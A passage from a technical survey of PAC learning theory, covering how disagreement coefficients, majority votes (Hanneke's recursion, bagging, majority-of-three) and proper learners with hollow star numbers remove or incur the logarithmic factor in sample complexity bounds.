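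For intervals, the coefficient depends on the target. Let P be continuous and let the target interval have probability w. An interval that differs from the target with probability r < w must overlap it, and each of its endpoints must lie within probability r of the target's, on either side, so the disagreement region has probability at most 4r. Once r reaches w, B(r) also contains tiny intervals anywhere on the line, so the disagreement region is the whole line and the ratio of its probability to r is at most 1/w. So θ is at most 4 or 1/w, whichever is larger. It grows with the sample size only when the target is empty or very small.

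Giné and Koltchinskii, in *Concentration inequalities and asymptotic results for ratio type empirical processes*, showed that a bounded coefficient removes the logarithm of m. In the realisable case their result implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent hypothesis satisfies, up to a constant factor,

er(h) ≤ (1/m) · ( d log θ(d/m) + log(1/δ) ).

Their argument relies on a deep concentration inequality of Talagrand. Hanneke found a direct proof, which applies the VC bound twice.

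Split the sample into two halves. Let D be the disagreement region of the hypotheses consistent with the first half, and let p be its probability. A hypothesis consistent with the whole sample is also consistent with the first half, so it can err only inside D. About pm/2 examples of the second half fall in D, and except with small probability at least pm/4 do. Given that they fall there, they are independent draws from P restricted to D. We can therefore apply the VC bound inside D, with pm/4 examples in place of m. It limits the probability of a mistake given that a point lies in D. To get the error itself, we multiply by p, which cancels the p in the number of examples and leaves

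er(h) ≤ (8/m) · ( d log₂(epm/(2d)) + log₂(4/δ) ).

The logarithm now contains pm/d instead of m/d, so we need to show that p is small. If every hypothesis consistent with the first half has error at most r, all of them belong to B(r), and p is at most θr. The ordinary VC bound gives an r of order d log(m/d)/m. Then pm/d is of order θ log(m/d), and its logarithm is about log θ + log log(m/d), already a large improvement on log(m/d). To remove the double logarithm, we use induction on the sample size, which lets us apply the improved error bound to the first half instead of the ordinary one. This makes both r and p smaller and leaves only log θ, up to a constant factor.

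Hanneke's bound with the star number comes from the same splitting. The argument that sets one example aside shows that p is of order s/m on average for every P, and Hanneke proves a version that holds with high probability. Then pm/d is of order s/d, which gives the term d log(s/d). The star number also limits θ(r₀). Hanneke and Yang proved that the largest value of θ(r₀) over all distributions and targets is exactly the smaller of s and 1/r₀.

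### Half-spaces through the origin

Half-spaces have an infinite star number, so for some distributions their consistent hypotheses do suffer the logarithm. Balcan and Long proved in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) that it disappears for a large family of natural distributions, if the boundaries pass through the origin. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is a concave function. The Gaussian distribution and the uniform distribution on any convex body are examples. Their theorem also assumes that P is isotropic, meaning that the coordinates have mean zero, variance one and no correlation. Every consistent half-space in n dimensions then has an error of order

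(n + log(1/δ))/m.

The disagreement coefficient alone does not give this result. Under a Gaussian P in n dimensions, a half-space tilted by a small angle α errs only in the wedge between its boundary and the target's. Most of the wedge's probability lies within about α of the target's boundary. But half-spaces can tilt in many directions, and their wedges together extend to a distance of about α√n. The coefficient is therefore about 2.5√n, and the bound of Giné and Koltchinskii still contains a factor of order log n.

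Balcan and Long instead consider only a thin band around the target's boundary, a few times α wide. Its probability is proportional to α, without the √n, and it contains all but a small fixed fraction of each wedge. Suppose the first half of the sample has reduced all errors to r. Applied inside the band, the VC bound then bounds the probability of mistakes there without a growing logarithm. Mistakes outside the band have probability at most a fixed fraction of r, so each doubling of the sample reduces them too. Hanneke extended the method to arbitrary classes, using a fraction of 1/16, and recovered the theorem for half-spaces as a special case.

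The logarithm can return, with a smaller constant, if boundaries need not pass through the origin. Let P be uniform on a disc, which is log-concave, and let the target be a half-plane that misses the disc, so that every label is "no". A wrong half-plane can cut off a cap at the edge of the disc. The number of separate caps of probability ε that fit around the edge grows like ε^(−1/3). Ruling out all of these half-planes requires a sample point in each cap, which takes about (1/ε) · ⅓ ln(1/ε) draws.

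### A fixed distribution and a growing sample

The worst-case rate allows P to change with the sample size m. In the coupon example, the most harmful number of equally likely points is about m/ln m, so the worst distribution changes as m grows. In practice, the data source usually stays the same as the sample grows. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied how fast the expected error of the worst consistent learner shrinks when P is fixed and the constants may depend on P and the target.

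They found that only four rates are possible for a class of at least three hypotheses, unless some consistent learners never converge on that class.

| Class | Rate for consistent learners | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | e^(−m) | Single-point rules on 100 points |
| Infinite, without an infinite star-eluder sequence | 1/m | Half-lines on the whole numbers |
| With an infinite star-eluder sequence, but finite VC dimension | log(m)/m | Single-point rules on the whole numbers; half-planes |
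| Infinite VC dimension | Arbitrarily slow | Rules that answer "yes" on at least half of one block, in a domain of blocks of 2, 4, 8, … points |

For a finite class, every hypothesis with positive error eventually misclassifies an example as the sample grows. On the 100 points, the probability that any wrong rule still fits the sample after 2,000 draws is about two in ten million.

On the whole numbers, a single distribution can leave some consistent rule with error of order ln(m)/m at every sample size m. Suppose the numbers are divided into blocks, where the k-th block has total probability 2^(−k), shared equally among 4^k points. Each point in the block then has probability 8^(−k), and collecting all of them takes about 8^k ln(4^k) draws. Just before that, some single-point rule is still consistent and has error 8^(−k), which for large k is about two thirds of ln(m)/m. As m grows, the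 same argument applies to the next block.

A star-eluder sequence generalises this construction. It is an infinite sequence of points, divided into blocks of 1, 2, 3 and so on points. Each block must be a star set, centred at the target, for the hypotheses that agree with the target on all earlier blocks.

A class with such a sequence must have an infinite star number, but Hanneke and Xu show that the converse is false, because star sets of different sizes may need different centres. One example uses a row of blocks, the k-th of which has k points. Each rule in the class has one chosen block. It is "no" on all earlier blocks, "yes" on all later ones, and "yes" on the chosen block with at most one exception. The k points of block k form a star set centred on the rule with that chosen block and no exception, so s is infinite and the worst-case rate is log(m)/m. When the target is a fixed rule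 of this form, the first "yes" in the sample rules out every rule whose chosen block comes after the block containing that "yes", leaving only finitely many. If the target is "no" everywhere, no star set centred on it has more than two points. So for every fixed P, the rate is at most 1/m. Hanneke and Xu leave open whether some simple number, comparable to the VC dimension, separates the classes with rate 1/m from those with rate log(m)/m.

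With P fixed, a badly chosen consistent hypothesis can increase the error by much more than a logarithmic factor. For single-point rules on the whole numbers, the error of a learner that answers "no" until it sees a "yes" shrinks exponentially, while the worst consistent learner's error shrinks at the rate log(m)/m. For the blocks in the last row of the table, a good learner's error also shrinks exponentially, but a bad consistent learner's error can shrink arbitrarily slowly.

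### Competing with a learner that knows the distribution

A learner designed for a particular P may need far fewer examples than the VC dimension suggests. For some classes and families of distributions, learners that know P reach low error quickly, at a uniform rate across the family, but at every sample size, any learner that does not know P does hardly better than guessing on some distribution in the family.

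*Relatively Smart* (2026), by Dughmi and Pour, proposes a weaker benchmark. It pairs each specialised learner with a certifier, a function that estimates the learner's error from an unlabelled sample. The certifier is sound if, under every distribution, not only P, its average estimate is at least the learner's expected error for the least favourable target. An error rate counts towards the benchmark only if some specialised learner has a sound certifier whose average estimate under P is no higher than that rate. A learner designed for P may fail on another distribution that looks the same in a small sample, and a sound certifier must then return a high estimate for both.

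Dughmi and Pour (2026), in *Relatively Smart II*, proved that every consistent learner that outputs a member of H can compete with this benchmark. Let ε(P, m) be the best certifiable error with m examples. For every η > 0, a consistent learner that receives at least 256(m + 1)²/η examples has expected error at most

128 · ε(P, m) + η.

The proof draws a pool from P, whose size is a large multiple of m², and then draws m points at random from the pool. By the birthday paradox, these points probably contain no repeats, so the certifier can hardly distinguish them from m fresh draws from P. By soundness, the specialised learner must then also have a small error when the examples come from the pool. But m points have at most 2^m labellings, so the learner can produce at most 2^m rules from a given set of m points. If H contained 2^(m+1) hypotheses that all differed from one another on a substantial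 fraction of the pool, the learner could not approximate all of them. A modest number of hypotheses therefore approximates all of H on the pool. The ghost-sample argument, with these representatives in place of the labellings, then bounds the error of every consistent hypothesis.

The guarantee covers classes of infinite VC dimension, for which the VC bound gives no guarantee, but it is much less informative when the VC dimension is small. With m = 100 and η = 0.01, it requires about 261 million examples, and the factor 128 makes it trivial unless the certifiable error is below 0.8 per cent. A quadratic increase in the sample is also large enough to mask any logarithmic factor, so the theorem does not show that consistent learners avoid the logarithm. The constants could in principle be improved, but the quadratic increase is essentially necessary. Dughmi and Pour proved in *Relatively Smart*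 that no learner restricted to labelled examples can meet the benchmark with a sample of order m^(2−β), for any fixed β > 0.

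## Can a vote among consistent hypotheses remove the logarithm?

Hanneke's learner matches the lower bound of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples for every class, which settled a question that had been open for decades. It trains many consistent hypotheses on overlapping parts of the sample and takes their majority vote. The vote need not belong to H, even though each hypothesis in it does, so the learner is improper. The main lemma of the proof is the VC bound itself.

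### Predicting one point at a time

An earlier learner had removed the logarithm from the average error. In *Predicting {0,1}-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points* (Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, 1994), the learner receives m labelled examples and one new point, and must predict the new point's label.

The one-inclusion graph has a vertex for each labelling that H produces on these m + 1 points, and an edge between any two labellings that differ at exactly one point. The learner gives every edge a direction, using only the positions of the points and not their labels. If only one labelling fits the m known labels, the learner predicts the label it gives the new point. Otherwise two labellings fit, and they are joined by an edge because they differ only at the new point. The learner then predicts the new point's label from the labelling that this edge points to.

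In each of m + 1 rounds, we hide a different label and the learner predicts it from the others. The graph and its edge directions stay the same throughout. The learner errs exactly when the edge for the hidden label points away from the true labelling, so its total number of mistakes is the number of edges that leave that labelling. If at most d edges leave each labelling, the learner makes at most d mistakes. Every order of independent draws is equally likely, so the learner's expected error on a new point is at most d/(m + 1).

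The single-point rules from the coupon example show how much the directions matter. On m + 1 different points, the graph is a star, with the all-"no" labelling at the centre and an edge to each labelling with a single "yes". Pointing every edge to the centre gives the learner that answers "no" until it sees a "yes", and at most one edge leaves any labelling. If every edge points outward, m + 1 edges leave the centre, and the learner is wrong in every round when the target answers "no" everywhere.

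Good directions always exist. The first step is to show that the graph has at most d times as many edges as labellings, by the induction that proved the Sauer–Shelah lemma. There, deleting a point x from a family F gave two smaller families with |F| = |F₁| + |F₂|, where F₂ has VC dimension at most d − 1. Exactly |F₂| edges of F join labellings that differ at x. Every other edge becomes an edge of F₁ when x is deleted. Two edges can merge only if both ends of the merged edge lie in F₂, so the edges of F₂ make up for the loss. The number of edges in F is therefore at most

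d|F₁| + (d − 1)|F₂| + |F₂| = d|F|.

The same limit holds for any subset of the labellings, because a subset cannot have a larger VC dimension. So any collection of k edges touches at least k/d labellings. By Hall's marriage theorem, we can assign each edge to one of its two ends so that no labelling receives more than d edges. To complete the construction, we direct each edge away from its assigned end.

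For d = 10, this learner needs 999 examples for an expected error of 1 per cent. Yi Li, Philip Long and Aravind Srinivasan proved in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) that no learner can improve the general bound by more than a factor tending to 1. The learner builds a new graph for each point it labels, so its predictions across the domain may not match any single member of H.

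### From a low average to high confidence

A low average error does not ensure a low error with probability at least 1 − δ. Markov's inequality guarantees only that the error exceeds d/(δ(m + 1)) with probability at most δ. In the running example, with d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, getting this bound down to ε takes about 100,000 examples.

The usual repair is to train on several separate blocks of data. By Markov's inequality, each block's predictor has an error above twice its average with probability at most 1/2. With log₂(1/δ) blocks, at least one predictor is good with probability 1 − δ, and the learner can find it by testing them all on further examples. But each block contains only a fraction 1/log₂(1/δ) of the data, so the sample complexity is of order

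(d/ε) log(1/δ).

The confidence term now multiplies d instead of being added to it. In the running example, with constants set to 1 and natural logarithms, this gives about 4,600 examples, compared with 5,070 for the VC bound and 1,460 for the lower bound. The repair replaces a factor of log(1/ε) with one of log(1/δ), which helps only if δ is larger than ε.

Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the one-inclusion graph learner achieves the optimal high-probability error bound without modification. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) report in *Majority-of-Three* that this conjecture turned out to be false. For any δ above a constant times d/m, there are a class, a distribution and a choice of edge directions for which the error is of order d/(δm) with probability at least δ. The bound from Markov's inequality therefore cannot, in general, be improved by more than a constant factor for this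 learner.

### Two hypotheses rarely err together

Hans Simon made the decisive step in 2015, using ordinary consistent hypotheses instead of graphs. In Hanneke's description of the central idea, h is any rule with error p, and g is a member of H consistent with n examples drawn independently of h. We want the probability that h and g are both wrong on a new point.

The calculation is the one used earlier for the disagreement region, with the error region of h in its place. Unless p is already of order log(1/δ)/n, at least pn/2 of the n examples fall in this region with high probability, and g labels all of them correctly. Applying the VC bound inside the region and multiplying by p limits the probability that both err to

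(4/n) · (d log₂(epn/d) + log₂(2/δ)).

The logarithm now contains pn/d instead of n/d. If h is a consistent hypothesis trained on n other examples, p is at most of order d log(n/d)/n, so the logarithm shrinks to about log log(n/d).

Suppose d = 10, δ = 0.01 and each hypothesis is fitted to a million examples. The VC bound limits p to 0.040 per cent. In the bound on the probability that both hypotheses err, the logarithm that multiplies d falls from 19.0 to 6.8, but the constant in front doubles, so the limit falls only to 0.030 per cent.

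Simon repeated the argument to bound the probability that K hypotheses, trained on separate data, all err at the same point. A majority vote of 2K − 1 hypotheses is wrong only where at least K of them are. The resulting sample complexity is of order

(4^K √K / ε) · (d log^(K)(1/ε) + K + log(1/δ)),

where log^(K) means the logarithm taken K times in succession. For ε = 0.000001, the base-2 logarithm is 19.9, its logarithm is 4.3, and the logarithm of that is 2.1. But a larger K also increases the number of ways in which K of the hypotheses can err together, from 3 for K = 2 to 10 for K = 3 and 35 for K = 4. With the best choice of K, a factor remains that grows extremely slowly as ε shrinks.

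### Hanneke's recursive vote

Hanneke removed the remaining factor by letting the training sets overlap. The algorithm keeps a working set S, which is at first the whole sample, and a reserve T, which is at first empty. If S has at most three examples, the algorithm outputs S and T together as one subsample. Otherwise it divides S into quarters S₀, S₁, S₂ and S₃, with any remainder going to S₀, and calls itself three times. Each call has S₀ as its working set:

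- call 1 adds S₂ and S₃ to the reserve;
- call 2 adds S₁ and S₃;
- call 3 adds S₁ and S₂.

When the recursion ends, the learner trains a consistent hypothesis on each subsample and outputs the majority vote of these hypotheses. With 1,024 examples, there are five levels of recursion and 3⁵ = 243 subsamples of 683 examples each. With m examples, there are about m^0.79 subsamples, each containing about two thirds of the data. Selecting them takes little computation, so the learner runs in polynomial time if a consistent hypothesis can be found in polynomial time.

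The proof is by induction on m. The claim is that, whatever correctly labelled examples the reserve contains, the vote has with probability at least 1 − δ an error of at most

(1800/(m + 1)) · (d + ln(18/δ)).

For m up to about 7,000, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the bound holds trivially. For larger m, let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the majority votes within the three calls. Each call has a working set of about m/4 examples, so the induction hypothesis limits the error of each hᵢ to about four times the desired bound. The induction step must remove this factor of four.

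Call 1 never uses S₁, so h₁ is independent of S₁. Every hypothesis g from calls 2 and 3 is consistent with S₁, so Simon's argument applies to h₁ together with any such g. The same holds for h₂ with S₂ and for h₃ with S₃.

In Simon's own analysis, the error p of the first hypothesis still contained a logarithm. Here the induction hypothesis has already limited p to order (d + ln(1/δ))/m, so pm/d no longer grows with m. Apart from the confidence term, the logarithm in the inequality is now ln(8,807), about 9.1, at every sample size. With the other constants, the probability that h₁ and g are both wrong is less than

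(150/(m + 1)) · (d + ln(18/δ)).

The last step extends the bound from pairs of hypotheses to the whole vote. If the overall vote is wrong at a point x, at least half of all the hypotheses are wrong there, so at least one of the three sub-votes is wrong too. That sub-vote contains a third of all the hypotheses, so at least 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 of all hypotheses are wrong at x and belong to the other two calls. This is at least a quarter of the hypotheses in those calls. If we pick one of the three sub-votes at random, and then a random hypothesis from the other two calls, both are wrong at x with probability at least 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The error of the overall vote is therefore at most 12 times the average probability that such a pair errs together, which gives the constant 12 × 150 = 1,800. The proof uses nine events that each fail with probability at most δ/9, so the total probability of failure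 is at most δ.

The main lemma in this induction is the VC bound exactly as stated at the start, including the logarithm. The bound is loose only when the number of examples is large compared with d. The error region of a nearly optimal sub-vote contains only a constant times d + ln(1/δ) examples, so the logarithm increases the bound there by only a constant factor.

### The size of the constants

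The constant 1,800 makes the guarantee useless at ordinary sample sizes. In the running example, the guarantee requires 3.1 million examples, about a hundred times as many as the VC bound, and the vote would then contain 177,147 hypotheses. For d = 10 and δ = 0.01, Hanneke's explicit bound drops below the VC bound only when m exceeds about 10^474. The proved gain is therefore purely asymptotic, although the vote may perform far better than guaranteed.

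The constant c is so large because the induction requires it to be at least about 198 · ln(4.9c), and the smallest such c is close to 1,800. Hanneke expected that reducing the constant by more than about a factor of ten would require a substantially different analysis, or even a different algorithm.

### Bagging

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregation, is a method that Leo Breiman proposed in 1996 and that practitioners have long used. It draws random subsamples from the data with replacement, trains a hypothesis on each and takes a majority vote. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that it matches the lower bound for every class. Draw at least 18 ln(2m/δ) subsamples, each of a fixed size between 0.02m and m. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the vote has an error of at most

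a · (d + ln(1/δ))/m,

where a is a constant that Larsen does not specify. For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, 262 subsamples are enough, while Hanneke's recursion produces 2,187.

Hanneke's proof does not carry over directly to random subsamples. In his recursion, a third of the subsamples all leave out the same quarter of the data, and that quarter serves as an independent test of the vote among them. But k random subsamples together cover all but a fraction of the sample that shrinks exponentially with k, so little independent data remains once k is large.

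Larsen instead compares the actual vote with an ideal one over every possible bootstrap subsample. If more than two thirds of the hypotheses in the ideal vote are correct at a point, a vote over a few hundred random subsamples will very probably give the same answer. The rest of the proof bounds the probability that the ideal vote lacks this margin, reusing ideas from Hanneke's analysis.

### Three hypotheses are enough

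The simplest voting scheme splits the sample into three equal blocks, runs the same consistent learner on each, and takes the majority vote of the three resulting hypotheses. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues proved that, for any consistent learner, the expected error of this vote is of order d/m, without a logarithm.

The proof sorts points by how often the learner gets them wrong. Let p(x) be the probability, over a random block of n examples, that the trained hypothesis errs at x. Two hypotheses trained on independent blocks both err at x with probability p(x)². Now let R be the set of points where p(x) lies between 2^(−i) and twice that. The average error inside R is at least 2^(−i). By the VC bound applied inside R, it is also at most of order

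d log(eP(R)n/d)/(P(R)n).

Both can be true only if P(R) is at most of order i · 2^i · d/n. The points in R therefore add at most about 4^(−i) · i · 2^i · d/n = i · 2^(−i) · d/n to the probability that both hypotheses err. Summed over all i, this is of order d/n. The vote errs only where at least two of the three hypotheses do, and there are three possible pairs, so its error probability is at most three times this sum. For a single hypothesis, p(x) replaces p(x)², so the terms lose the factor 2^(−i) and no longer shrink as i grows.

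A bound on the average still leaves the question of high confidence. The 2024 analysis gave an error of order

(d/m) log log(min(m/d, 1/δ)) + (1/m) log(1/δ),

which is optimal when δ is a constant or smaller than d^(−d), but not in between. The paper conjectured that the double logarithm was an artefact of the proof.

The double logarithm cannot be removed for a closely related vote, Simon's three-member version with nested training sets. Its hypotheses are trained on the first block, the first two blocks, and all three blocks. Each gets at least as much data as it would with separate blocks, yet for some class, distribution and consistent learner, the error of the vote is at least of order (d/m) log log(m/d) with probability at least 2/3. This can happen because a learner given the first block can reconstruct the hypothesis trained on it, and can then choose to err where that hypothesis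 is wrong. Separate blocks don't give the learner the information it needs to do this.

Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved the conjecture. With probability at least 1 − δ, the vote of three independently trained hypotheses has an error of at most

10⁷ · (d + ln(1/δ))/m.

Their proof bounds the high moments of the overlap, which is the probability that two hypotheses err at the same new point. The q-th moment is the probability that two independent hypotheses are both wrong at all of q random test points. The proof adds these points one at a time. At each step, it considers the set of points where the probability of a further mistake, given the earlier ones, exceeds a certain threshold, and uses the VC bound to show that this set is small. The q-th moment is then at most (C(d + q)/m)^q for some constant C, and choosing q close to ln(1/δ) gives the theorem.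 Rawal first found a longer proof, and the two authors then used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro to search for this shorter one.

In the running example, the explicit constant gives a sample size of about 15 billion. The VC bound gives about 140,000 for the same learner. The vote's error is at most half the sum of the three individual errors, so it is at most ε if each hypothesis has an error of at most 2ε/3. The VC bound guarantees this with about 46,700 examples per block.

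### Leaving out one example at a time

The best constants come from a proof that does not use the VC bound. In *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, Aden-Ali and colleagues use a vote to fix the one-inclusion graph's weakness at high confidence. They train one predictor on the first t examples for every t from m/4 to m − 1 and take the majority vote of these 3m/4 predictors.

Suppose we test each predictor on the next example in the sample. The predictor trained on t examples errs with probability at most d/(t + 1). From t = m/4 onwards, these bounds add up to about d ln 4, or 1.4d, however large m is. Starting from t = 1 would give a sum of order d ln m, so the vote leaves out the predictors trained on little data.

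To show that the number of mistakes is rarely much larger, the proof reveals the sample backwards. Fix which examples make up the first t + 1, but not their order, and everything that comes after them. Each of these t + 1 examples is equally likely to be the one in the last position, so the probability of a mistake at this step is still at most d/(t + 1), whatever happened at the later positions. A sum of such events exceeds a constant times d + ln(1/δ) only with small probability. Read forwards, each test is an unbiased estimate of one predictor's true error, so the average true error is also small. The vote is wrong only where at least half of the predictors are, which at most doubles that average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

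9.64 · (d + ln(2/δ))/m.

This is the guarantee mentioned earlier that about 14,750 examples are enough. The proof relies only on leaving out examples, so it also extends to some problems in which consistent hypotheses can fail, such as classification with an unlimited number of labels.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, combine this method with ordinary consistent hypotheses. Their learner, binomial bagging, trains a hypothesis on each of the 2^m subsets of the sample and takes the majority vote. They use a short counting argument to show that the learner makes at most 60d mistakes in total when it predicts each example from the others.

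Let q be the number of mistakes. If the learner errs on a left-out example, at least half of the subsets without that example, and so at least a quarter of all subsets, produce a hypothesis that is wrong on it. On average, a subset's hypothesis is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of the q examples. Since no hypothesis is wrong on more than q, at least 1/16 of the subsets produce a hypothesis that is wrong on q/5 or more.

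By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the hypotheses show at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong on these q examples (if q is at least d). Some pattern with at least q/5 mistakes must therefore come from at least 2^m/(16(eq/d)^d) subsets. But a hypothesis is never wrong on an example it was trained on, so every such subset leaves out the same q/5 or more examples. At most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do. Comparing the two counts gives

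2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d,

which is false once q reaches 60d.

Applying the vote over prefixes to this learner turns the count into an optimal high-probability bound. With the constants of Aden-Ali and colleagues, the error is at most 9.64(60d + ln(2/δ))/m. Training on every subset is impossible in practice, but a vote over a modest number of random subsets approximates the full vote. The table compares the guarantees for d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01.

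| Learner | Hypotheses or predictors in the vote | Sufficient number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Any consistent hypothesis, VC bound | 1 | 29,500 |
| Hanneke's recursion | about m^0.79 | 3.1 million |
| Bagging | 18 ln(2m/δ) | constant not specified |
| One-inclusion graphs on prefixes | 3m/4 | 14,750 |
| Majority of three | 3 | 15 billion |
| Binomial bagging on prefixes | every subset of each prefix | 584,000 |

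Another recent proof trains a learner on one randomly chosen member of each of m pairs of examples, then measures how much information the learner's mistakes on all 2m examples give about which ones it was trained on. *The optimal information complexity of VC learning* (2026) constructs a randomised majority of five for which this information is at most of order d, the first such result for any learner. Together with a limit on the learner's training error, this result again implies the optimal PAC bound.

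### Votes against an adversary

Voting matters even more when an adversary may alter the new points. In adversarially robust learning, each point x has a set of permitted perturbations, such as all images whose pixels each differ at most slightly from those of x. Robust error is the probability that some permitted perturbation of a new point receives the wrong label. In the realisable case, some member of H has robust error zero, and the learner can train hypotheses that are correct on every permitted perturbation of every example.

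For one class H of VC dimension 1 and one choice of perturbations, no learner that must choose its hypothesis from H succeeds, however many examples it has. Montasser, Hanneke and Nathan Srebro had earlier shown that an improper learner can always succeed if the VC dimension d is finite, but the best general bound on its sample size was exponential in d.

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that bagging such hypotheses achieves a robust error of order (d + log(1/δ))/m for every class and every choice of perturbations. Hanneke and Shaeiri independently obtained the same rate with binomial bagging, as well as the optimal rate for the agnostic case. Their counting proof needs only a small change, which is to fix one perturbation that the vote mislabels for each left-out example on which it fails, and to count mistakes at these perturbed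 points instead. A hypothesis trained on the original example is still correct at the perturbed point. So even for the worst choice of perturbations, robust learning requires no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor.

The vote uses more hypotheses in robust learning. Three are enough in ordinary learning, where the vote has to be right at one new point. In robust learning, it has to be right at every perturbation of that point at once, and an adversary can search for a perturbation where most members of a small vote are wrong. Montasser uses on the order of d* + log(1/δ) hypotheses, where d* is the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension after points and hypotheses exchange roles. It equals d for half-spaces but can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1.

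Extra data cannot replace these hypotheses. For every d and every sample size, Montasser constructs classes with the largest possible d*. Suppose a learner can access the class only by training robust hypotheses, and trains at most d* − 1 of them. Then for at least one of these classes and some distribution, its robust error exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

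## Can a single hypothesis from the class remove it?

For some classes, a single hypothesis from H can remove the logarithmic factor, but for others every learner that outputs a member of H incurs it. A majority vote among half-lines is the half-line with the median threshold, so it stays in H. Most majority votes fall outside the class. For example, the vote of three rectangles can be positive on an L-shaped region, and the vote of three different single-point rules is negative everywhere.

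A proper learner must output one member of H. *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (Chase and Mehalel, 2026) gives several reasons for wanting this. H may list the feasible decisions or a player's available moves in a game, so nobody could carry out a rule outside H. The designer may also have chosen H because people can interpret its rules.

Requiring the learner to output a hypothesis from H increases the number of examples needed by at most a factor of order log(1/ε). The VC bound covers every hypothesis in H that fits the sample, so outputting any of them gives a proper learner that needs at most order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

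### A class with one rule missing

In the coupon example, a learner could avoid the logarithm by choosing the rule in the class that always answers "no". Suppose we remove that rule. The domain has 101 points, and H consists of the 101 single-point rules. The target answers "yes" at one point z, and P is uniform on the other 100 points, so z never appears in the sample and every label is "no".

An improper learner that answers "no" everywhere has error zero. A proper learner must name a point, and its error is zero if it names z and 1 per cent otherwise. To get below 1 per cent it has to find z, but z is the only point that never appears in the sample, so the learner cannot distinguish it from the other points it has not yet seen. If we choose z at random and u points are unseen, the learner picks z with probability 1/u. To pick z 99 per cent of the time, it needs about 850 examples. The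 improper learner that answers "no" until it sees a "yes" needs only 459 for every distribution and every target in this class.

With about 1/ε points instead of 100, the proper learner needs order (1/ε) log(1/ε) examples. Bousquet and colleagues prove that for every d there is a class of VC dimension d in which every proper learner needs order

(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε

examples, for all ε below 1/8 and δ below 1/100. They adapt an argument that Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz used in 2014 for problems with many labels, and they describe the result as folklore that several people had found independently.

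Their class divides the domain into blocks of different sizes. Each rule has one block in which it labels exactly d − 1 points "yes" and the rest "no", and it labels every point outside that block "yes". In the running example, with d = 10 and ε = 0.01, we use a block of 234 points. The target labels 9 of them "yes", and these have probability zero. The other 225 each have probability 1/225, or about 0.44 per cent.

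A proper learner has to name nine "yes" points in this block, and its error exceeds 1 per cent if more than two of them are wrong. It takes about 710 draws on average until only nine of the 225 points are missing from the sample. Even then 18 points are unseen, and the learner cannot tell which nine the target labels "yes". On average, half of its nine choices are wrong, which makes its error 2 per cent. An improper learner can answer "no" on the whole block and make no mistakes.

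*On the Information Complexity of Proper Learners for VC Classes* (2020) uses this lower bound to disprove two conjectures about proper learners.

### Hollow stars and the dual Helly number

The 101 single-point rules can produce every labelling that differs from "all no" at one point, but not "all no" itself. A hollow star is a list of labelled points that no rule in H fits, but changing any one label gives a list that some rule in H fits. The hollow star number is the size of the largest hollow star, or infinity if there are arbitrarily large ones. For the 101 rules it is 101. The star number, introduced earlier, is defined the same way, except that some rule in H must fit the list before any label is changed.

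This difference matters a great deal for half-planes, whose star number is infinite but whose hollow star number is 4. A triangle with its three corners labelled "yes" and its centre labelled "no" is an example. No half-plane fits these labels, but one does if we change any single label. For half-spaces in n dimensions, the hollow star number is n + 2. For intervals it is 3, and the labels "yes", "no", "yes" on three points in a row are an example.

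The dual Helly number describes the same obstacle. It is the smallest k such that every set of labelled points that no rule in H fits has a subset of at most k points that no rule in H fits. The name comes from Helly's 1923 theorem that if a finite family of convex sets in n dimensions has no common point, then some n + 1 or fewer of those sets have no common point.

Adding the "all no" rule back to the 101 single-point rules lowers the dual Helly number from 101 to 2, because any labelling that no rule fits then contains two points labelled "yes" or one point with both labels. Enlarging H can therefore make proper learning easier without changing the VC dimension, which is 1 in both cases.

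The dual Helly number and the hollow star number are equal whenever the dual Helly number is finite. They are also equal if every set of labelled points that no rule fits has a finite subset that no rule fits, which is true of every finite class. They can differ for other infinite classes. For example, no half-line of the form "at least t", with t ≥ 0, labels every non-negative number "no", but for any finite set of points, some half-line labels them all "no". The dual Helly number of this class is therefore infinite, although its hollow star number is 2.

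### Moving a vote back into the class

If H has a finite dual Helly number k, a majority vote of its members can be replaced with a single member of H that nearly agrees with it. For any finite collection of hypotheses from H, some member of H agrees with the majority at every point where fewer than a fraction 1/k of the collection disagrees with it. Otherwise, by the definition of k, there would be a set of at most k such points on which no single member of H matches the majority everywhere. But fewer than 1/k of the hypotheses in the collection disagree with the majority at each point in this set, so at least one of them agrees with the majority at all of the points. This is a contradiction, because that hypothesis is in H.

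Bousquet and colleagues build a proper learner on this fact. It modifies Hanneke's recursive vote by training k + 1 hypotheses on overlapping parts of the sample and outputting a member of H that agrees with their majority wherever at most one of them dissents. The output can be wrong only at points where at least two of the k + 1 hypotheses are wrong. As in the analysis of votes, two such hypotheses rarely err together, and there are k(k + 1)/2 pairs to add up. The sample complexity is at most of order

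(k²/ε) · (d log k + log(1/δ)).

The learner may make mistakes on its own sample. A variant that is always consistent needs up to k times as many examples.

Their lower bound for proper learners uses a hollow star in place of the 101 single-point rules. If the hollow star number k is finite and ε is at most 1/k, every proper learner needs at least order

(d + log k + log(1/δ))/ε

examples. If it is infinite, there are arbitrarily small values of ε for which every proper learner needs order (1/ε) log(1/ε). So when the two numbers coincide, some proper learner achieves the 1/ε rate if they are finite, and none does if they are infinite.

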